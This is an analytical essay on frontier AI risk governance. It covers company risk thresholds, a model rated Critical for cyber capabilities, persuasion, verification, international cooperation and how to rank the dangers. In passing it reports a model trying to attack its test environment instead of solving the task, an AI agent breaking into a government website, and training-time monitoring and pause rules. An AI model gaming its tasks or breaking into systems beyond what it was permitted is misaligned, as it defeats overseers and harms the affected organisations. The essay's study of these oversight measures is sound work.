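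OpenAI's thresholds date from April 2025, and it repeated them almost word for word in its May 2026 framework. They may soon change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the policy that contains them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies be required to document why a large training run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

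### Ability or added harm?

Suppose a new model can break into a typical hospital's network by itself. Under OpenAI's approach, this ability could be enough to classify the model as High, regardless of who will use it. Google DeepMind's approach also requires an estimate of how many more attacks would succeed and how much damage they would do. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could be High for OpenAI and still fall below Google DeepMind's threshold.

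A company can test for an ability before release, when it can still change its plans. But the result depends on how the company words the threshold. Irregular and AISI, for example, seemed to disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra could defeat "hardened" targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 thresholds, points out that a model might help human hackers enormously before it can automate their work. It also called the Critical threshold "extremely high", yet OpenAI had a model that met that threshold less than a year and a half later.

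A threshold based on added harm is closer to what governments care about, and some industries already use limits on risk. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once per billion flight hours. For a single aircraft flying continuously, that is once in about 114,000 years. Engineers can check this limit because they can test parts and have records from millions of flights. Nobody has comparable records for AI-enabled attacks. Google DeepMind, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, also gives no number for "severe scale".

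Both kinds of threshold need a baseline. Google DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's threshold for helping novices make weapons uses the tools available in 2021. Fixed baselines are sensible because they prevent small improvements from adding up unnoticed from one release to the next. But OpenAI also considers marginal risk, so a rival's careless release could make OpenAI's model look more acceptable.

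A company could first test whether a model has a dangerous ability and, if it does, estimate the harm more closely. The hospital-hacking model would fail the first test, so the company would have to show why its safeguards and choice of customers keep the added harm low.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards before the release of a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. OpenAI first had to apply this stricter rule in August 2026, to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra.

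On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the government about the delay in Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

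OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, which was also a response to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models during training and testing, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

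On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model was Critical. Astra had built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a web page. In a test based on 20 recently published flaws in the engine that runs code in Google's Chrome browser, the model also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

In the same announcement, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of whether it could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who tried five independent tricks would have a 36% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. The chance of a successful attack should be lower, because OpenAI also uses other defences, such as automatic filters and extra monitoring of risky accounts, but it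 did not report a failure rate there for all the defences combined.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around a difficult hacking task instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, but Astra never did.

The rule led OpenAI to delay an important product and use a lot of computing power on monitoring. But OpenAI itself wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided that the safeguards were sufficient. An internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

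### How companies treat persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and models' ability to act autonomously. OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025. The categories it kept were biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

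OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. Instead of tracking persuasion, OpenAI said it would limit political campaigning with its products and investigate influence operations. Persuasion seems to fit the last criterion worst, because opinions usually change slowly and can change back.

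OpenAI's May 2026 framework gives the further reason that monitoring after release may address manipulation better than testing before release. The evidence partly supports this. A test can measure how far a chatbot moves someone's opinion, but it can't predict whether a propagandist will find an audience.

But OpenAI can monitor only its own systems. The operator who wanted to discredit Sanae Takaichi appears to have gone ahead with other models after ChatGPT refused to help. OpenAI also dropped the category a year before researchers found that AI models could out-persuade champion debaters. Under the old rules, it would have had to decide whether that result warranted stronger safeguards.

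Google DeepMind made the opposite choice in September 2025. It added a threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, again causing additional harm "at severe scale". This makes sense for the most dangerous kinds of deception. If a chatbot can persuade an officer to act on a false attack report, missiles may be launched before monitoring reveals the problem.

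Google DeepMind's threshold gives little protection against political manipulation because there is no agreed way to measure the harm. The company's testers could find that a model is extremely persuasive and still be unable to show that it has crossed the threshold, because they have no way to establish that the added harm is severe.

Google DeepMind's choice is still better. OpenAI's argument is a good reason to monitor models after release, but a company can do that without dropping the tests it runs beforehand.

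European rules have since led OpenAI to address manipulation in its documents again. Its May 2026 framework includes election interference and influence operations under "harmful manipulation". The framework defines three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI therefore hasn't specified how persuasive a model would have to be to need stronger safeguards.

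### Who can check a company's claim?

Anyone can check whether a company has published its safety framework. A claim that a model is below a threshold is much harder to check because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on private tests.

A company's claim that its model is above a risk threshold is easier to believe than a claim that it is below one. OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate Astra's danger and delay its own product, although a reputation for powerful models also attracts customers. Tests by Britain's AISI later provided some outside support for OpenAI's claim. GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, did not.

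A failed test is weaker evidence. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, so the results can show that a model is above a threshold but not that it is below it.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but the law gives it no power to test models. The Attorney General can sue a company over a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Companies must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the law doesn't require them to use any. In its framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside advice.

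Employees may be California's best check on AI companies. The state's law protects people who manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. But the protection covers only some of a company's staff, and lawmakers removed contractors from it before the bill passed.

The EU has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model, and appoint independent experts to test it. These powers are useful only if the Commission can find people with the necessary skills, many of whom work for the companies it would be checking.

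Government institutes such as AISI have some of those people, but they usually depend on companies for access to models before release. OpenAI now wants governments to strengthen public institutions so they can test models before release. OpenAI may benefit if its competitors face the same tests, but that is no reason to reject the idea. A more practical difficulty is that tests go out of date quickly, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

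## Do these risks justify joint action, and which should come first?

A law in California or Brussels binds the companies that do business there. It does little about a gang in another country that attacks a Californian hospital with a model it downloaded from a third. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that individual countries can't contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua. The case for joint action rests on four premises:

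1. the harm could be very large;
2. it crosses borders;
3. one country's safeguards fail if other countries have none;
4. states could agree on rules and check that everyone keeps them.

If the harm is small or stays within one country, that country's government can deal with it alone. If foreign safeguards make no difference, it needn't wait for them. And if nobody can check compliance, honest countries may be the only ones that follow the rules. Joint action also has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions long negotiations, less national sovereignty and fewer chances for countries to try out different rules.

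### How large is the harm, and how far does it spread?

A pandemic could kill millions of people, and a worse version of NotPetya could do about $100 billion of damage. The harm from losing control of AI is harder to estimate because the worst case has no precedent. Misinformation could do comparable harm in special cases, such as a forged report of an attack during a nuclear crisis, but nobody has shown that election propaganda does.

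Cyberattacks and runaway agents cross borders easily. The NotPetya attack on Ukraine also crippled a Danish shipping company, and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Contagious diseases also spread between countries, whereas anthrax mostly harms people near where it is released. The reach of misinformation varies more. Russia's propagandists work in many countries, but a false rumour that one hospital has run out of insulin interests few people abroad.

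### When do one country's safeguards depend on others?

Suppose five countries have advanced AI laboratories, and each country has a 4% chance a year of letting an agent escape and do serious damage worldwide. The chance of at least one escape in a given year is then about 18%. If one country makes its own laboratories perfectly safe, the chance falls to 15%. If all five halve their risk, it falls to 10%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a country may gain more from modest safety improvements in all five countries than from eliminating the risk in its own laboratories.

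Competition makes those improvements harder. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down in 2026 without waiting for an agreement, so *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) overstates the problem when it argues that companies and countries are in an arms race in which nobody can slow down alone. But a company that fears being overtaken may not stay slow for long. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a slowdown in September, he also warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

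Some safeguards work regardless of what other countries do. A hospital with offline backups can recover from ransomware whichever country's model the gang used, and a bank can deny a false rumour without foreign help. Limits on models do depend on other countries. The operators of the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, went ahead without ChatGPT. Biological defences include both kinds. A vaccine protects the country that has it, but if one DNA supplier turns a customer away, the customer can try another in a country that doesn't require screening.

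### Could states agree on rules and check them?

Governments find it hard to ban cyberattacks because they carry out such attacks themselves. In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including Russia and the United States, agreed at the UN that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers whom American prosecutors later identified as Russian military officers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The agreement was voluntary, and no inspector could have found the attack in advance.

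Governments agree more easily on fighting cybercrime than on limiting cyberattacks by states. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime lets police in member countries ask one another for electronic evidence, though Russia and China have never joined. Criminal and state attacks aren't always clearly separate, because some states tolerate gangs that attack only foreigners.

Almost every state has joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, but the treaty has no inspectors to check that members comply. The Soviet Union joined and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. AI may make cooperation on biological weapons easier, because much of the new danger comes from terrorists, and no government gains if they start a pandemic.

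No government wants to lose control of its AI systems, but each may fear that its rivals will break any promise to slow down. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore treats ways of checking compliance as crucial to any agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools don't work yet, but that inspectors inside data centres could often take their place. Inspections are a reasonable substitute in principle, but they would require the United States and China to let each other's inspectors, or an international body's, into some of their most sensitive buildings.

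Misinformation has the weakest case for joint action, because many states produce propaganda and even allies disagree about what speech is harmful. At the 2025 Paris summit, JD Vance warned against foreign rules that "tighten screws" on American technology companies. The University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance* says he was probably referring to EU and British online safety laws.

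Open-weight models can't be recalled once they are published, a problem that older arms treaties didn't have. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. An agreement on open-weight models would have to prevent dangerous releases and include every country capable of making one. Negotiators would also have little time, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

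| | Could the harm be very large? | Does it cross borders? | Do safeguards fail without other countries? | Could states agree and check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Yes, if one flaw exposes many organisations | Yes, through shared software | Partly: limits on models do, but backups and patches don't | Partly: against criminals, but not against their own hackers |
| Biological weapons | Yes, in a pandemic | Yes, if the disease is contagious | Largely: attackers can use another country's models or suppliers | They have agreed, but can't check well |
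| Loss of control | Yes in the worst case, though its likelihood is very uncertain | Yes, over the internet | Largely: an agent can escape from any country's laboratory | Possibly, if rivals accept inspections |
| Misinformation | Only in special cases, as far as anyone has shown | Sometimes | Mostly no: trusted local sources help regardless | No, apart from technical standards |

The case for joint action is strongest for biological weapons and loss of control, good for some measures against cyberattacks, and weak for misinformation as a whole. The recent attention to cyberattacks doesn't quite match this ranking. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) suggests this may be because sudden shocks make the consequences of inaction obvious, while short-term interests take priority over preventing slow, diffuse harm. This is a better explanation of governments' priorities than a justification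 for them.

There is an exception for misinformation. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) compared nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international work on content provenance, meaning records of where an image or recording came from. A photographer may use a Japanese camera and post the picture on an American app for readers in Kenya, so the record helps only if all the devices can read it. Keeping such records doesn't require anyone to decide what is true. Reporters Without Borders complained in *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action* that the 2025 Paris statement mentioned information integrity without committing to concrete measures. A shared provenance standard would be one such measure.

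### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Criminals use AI to clone voices and rob pensioners, and schoolboys use it to make sexual deepfakes of their classmates. Critics argue that attention to catastrophic risks, such as the rogue AI that presidents discuss, comes at these victims' expense. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial.

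Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe make people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a comparison group read nothing. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. Every group rated the immediate harms as more likely than the catastrophic ones.

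In one contrary result from the second experiment, people who had read the frightening headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was borderline statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests, and the larger third experiment found no such drop.

Other evidence suggests that the public is hard to distract from near-term harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when messages describe near and personal harms, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. They think extinction warnings have failed to mobilise people.

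But citizens don't set summit agendas, and as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The record on these is mixed. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which looks like displacement. But in the same announcement, it set up a team on criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and child sexual abuse. Three months later the United States made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Congress has still not passed a comparable law on frontier models, so in the United States the present harm came first.

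*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics who call catastrophic risk a distraction have to show that a trend such as AI hype exists, that talk of catastrophe caused it, and that it draws attention from present harms. The paper's simpler explanation for the hype is that ChatGPT increased both investment and fear. That is convincing about money but less so about officials' time, because an hour spent on one subject isn't available for another. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 doesn't mention fraud or sexual deepfakes, though victims of sexual deepfakes may lose little as a result, because most of the remedies are national laws.

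### Who gains from the warnings?

The heads of AI companies "pleaded" with the UN in September to regulate the technology they were designing, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). A cynic would call this advertising, because a product that could endanger humanity must be very powerful. Costly safety rules can also keep out smaller competitors, and security agencies can use a new threat to ask for bigger budgets. At the Security Council, Clement Delangue of Hugging Face warned against letting fear-based narratives drive decisions about AI.

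People have exaggerated risks before. In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, partly because people might use it to write misleading news. It published the model nine months later after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

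When people who warn of a risk stand to gain from the warning, that is a good reason to look for evidence from people who don't. There is plenty of such evidence for cyberattacks. The volunteers who maintain open-source software gain nothing from alarm about Anthropic's models, yet they have patched hundreds of the flaws those models found. No outsider can check a chief executive's estimate of the chance of human extinction in the same way, so it deserves less weight than warnings about cyberattacks.

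Companies may also have reasons to play dangers down. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare break-in. *Unmitigated?* (2026) compared the AI risks that the world's largest companies acknowledge with experts' severity ratings and found no clear relationship. How often companies talk about a danger is therefore a poor guide to how severe it is.

### Would resilience do more than restricting models?

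Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reviewed the 78 election deepfakes, think governments are wrong to favour "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures that build resilience include faster software repair, backups, and public information that people trust.

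Their main objection to nonproliferation is that it depends on a single barrier. The knowledge needed to train models is widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to maintain that barrier, and it fails if someone steals a model's weights. Restrictions also leave fewer companies in the market, and when many organisations depend on the same model, one flaw can expose them all.

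The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that AI has no physical bottleneck equivalent to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, which is hard to get. It also cites the US government's restrictions on exporting encryption software and its investigation of a programmer who had released some. The government later gave up most of these controls, and encryption made online banking possible. Automated tools for finding software flaws have been better than people at parts of the job for years, and defenders benefited because anyone could use the tools.

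Kapoor and Narayanan concede that criminals can use a new model at once, without the slow reorganisation businesses need to adopt AI, and that restricting access may help in the short run. They also acknowledge that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to work together.

These concessions suggest combining the two policies. A restriction that lasts a few months gives most organisations time to install existing patches. But many flaws have no patch, because open-source maintainers can't keep up with the flaws that AI finds. Restricting a model without paying for repairs therefore wastes much of the delay. The evidence supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view of where to spend money, but not their general hostility to restrictions.

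Their argument is weaker for biological weapons. They rightly say that screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials would help whether or not an attacker uses AI. But if those defences fail, people may wait most of a year for a vaccine, so relying on recovery is much more harmful than it is with ransomware. They also acknowledge that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

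Resilience is the best defense against misinformation, since propagandists already have all the AI they need. Laws can also help. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. A government can agree with them about frontier models and still punish people who make sexual deepfakes.

If resilience is the better policy, governments have less need to act jointly, because a country benefits from its own backups whatever its neighbours do. The main exception is open-source software. Every country uses it, so each can leave the others to pay for repairs. A joint fund for maintainers would address this without a treaty or inspectors.

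### Three ways to rank the dangers

Suppose a minister has $100 million to spend on one danger. For each danger, advisers estimate the yearly harm, the worst single event, and how much of the yearly harm the money would prevent. The figures are invented, and misinformation here includes only measurable losses, such as those from fraud and false financial rumours.

| Danger | Expected harm per year | Worst case | Harm the money would prevent per year |
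|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | $20 billion (1st) | $100 billion (3rd) | $2 billion, or 10% (2nd) |
| Misinformation | $6 billion (2nd) | $50 billion (4th) | $3 billion, or 50% (1st) |
| Biological weapons | $5 billion (3rd) | $10 trillion (2nd) | $1.5 billion, or 30% (3rd) |
| Loss of control | $3 billion (4th) | $60 trillion (1st) | $0.15 billion, or 5% (4th) |

Which risk should come first depends on the criterion governments use. Cyberattacks rank first by expected harm, loss of control by the severity of the worst case, and misinformation by how much difference funding can make. Advisers who agree on every estimate could therefore still recommend different priorities.

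The order could also easily change. The $3 billion in expected annual harm from loss of control assumes a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of losing $60 trillion. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $60 billion, three times that of cyberattacks, and money spent on loss of control would prevent as much harm as the same amount spent on misinformation. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor reject such calculations for AI because forecasters have neither similar past events nor a precise model to work from. They are right about loss of control, but their objection is weaker for fraud because there are plenty of past cases.

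Ranking risks by their worst case avoids having to guess small probabilities. *Big bang, low bar* defends the underlying principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. This is a good reason to investigate a danger but a poor way to divide a budget, because anyone can move a risk up the ranking by imagining a worse outcome.

Real survey answers show the same shift in order. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds, in which the experts could see one another's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated harm over five years on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 meant a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If nobody took new precautions, weapons and cyberattacks, which the survey combined, scored 3.49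 on average and false information scored 3.44. These averages were almost tied, but the experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 13% for false information.

In this survey, "false information" meant errors that AI systems spread by accident. Deliberate disinformation was a separate category, which 22% of the experts put among their top three concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 27%.

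The experts thought practical, cost-effective precautions would lower the chance of catastrophe from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 9% for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. These estimates give some idea of what policy could achieve, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work, and a risk that starts higher can fall by more percentage points. The percentages also look too high. Even with precautions, the panel gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried, and skilled forecasters tend to give extreme outcomes much lower odds than specialists do.

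The amount of harm a policy can prevent is the best guide for most spending, because preventing harm is the purpose of the spending. Used alone, this guide would favour small problems with easy solutions, so a government should also set some money aside for disasters from which a country might not recover. Biological defence has a good claim to money from both budgets. It never ranks first or last in the minister's table, and better disease monitoring and faster vaccines would also help in a natural epidemic.

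### Which proposals ask the least of rival states?

| Proposal | Premise it depends on most | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Shared incident reporting | The harm crosses borders | Companies and governments hide embarrassing incidents |
| Common tests | One country's safeguards fail without others | Results can reveal secrets, and tests go out of date |
| Narrow bans | States can agree on a clear line | Signing is much easier than checking |
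| An international body with inspectors | States can check one another | Rivals must open their laboratories or data centres |

**Shared incident reporting** needs the least trust, because a country that receives a warning benefits even if it distrusts the sender. The nuclear industry offers a precedent. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification within five months of the accident. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes an international classification of AI risks modelled on the scale that nuclear regulators use for accidents.

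However, an escaped AI agent leaves no radioactive cloud for other countries to detect, so they depend more on an honest report. Countries also need to agree on what to report. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues propose thresholds for identifying which incidents need an international response. Without such thresholds, officials could be overwhelmed by reports of minor failures.

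Common tests would make it harder for a company to move to a country with weaker rules, and small countries would not need to build their own testing institutes. Sharing tests is harder in biology, because a test that shows exactly how a model helps someone make a pathogen may itself contain dangerous information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that joint work on such tests could leak national security secrets. Rivals could share methods for testing with harmless substitutes and keep the sensitive results to themselves.

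**Narrow bans** are easier to agree on. Amodei suggested starting with rules that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Since states have already renounced those weapons, the ban would add little unless it also obliged them to make companies test and safeguard their models. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people support, goes further. The dangers it names include widespread disinformation and mass unemployment, and a red line for either would be hard to define. The Business and Human Rights Centre reports that more than 60 civil society organisations and experts want a global moratorium on frontier AI. A moratorium needs all four premises to hold, because one country that kept going could overtake the rest.

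**An international body** could just collect reports and set standards, as the leaders who signed the Call for Control suggested. A body that enforced limits would need inspectors, so it would depend on the least secure of the four premises. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so AI does have something like a physical bottleneck, contrary to what Kapoor and Narayanan argue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the supply chain for these chips is global, so inspections would need several countries' help. But counting chips wouldn't show inspectors what a criminal does with a model that is already public, and the bottleneck will matter less as training gets cheaper.

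The Paris Declaration of November 2026, also called the Paris Call, combines incident reporting with common tests. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. The text supports this criticism, since the signatories set no shared limits on risk, no deadlines and no penalties. In the version that the Dutch government published, they commit to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little of a company where no such standards exist. They do not commit to a permanent way of working together, and recognise only the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

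Even without penalties, nine governments are safer if they warn one another about escaped agents. But a limit on dangerous models would have to be enforceable and include the countries that build most of them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks, but neither the United States nor China signed.
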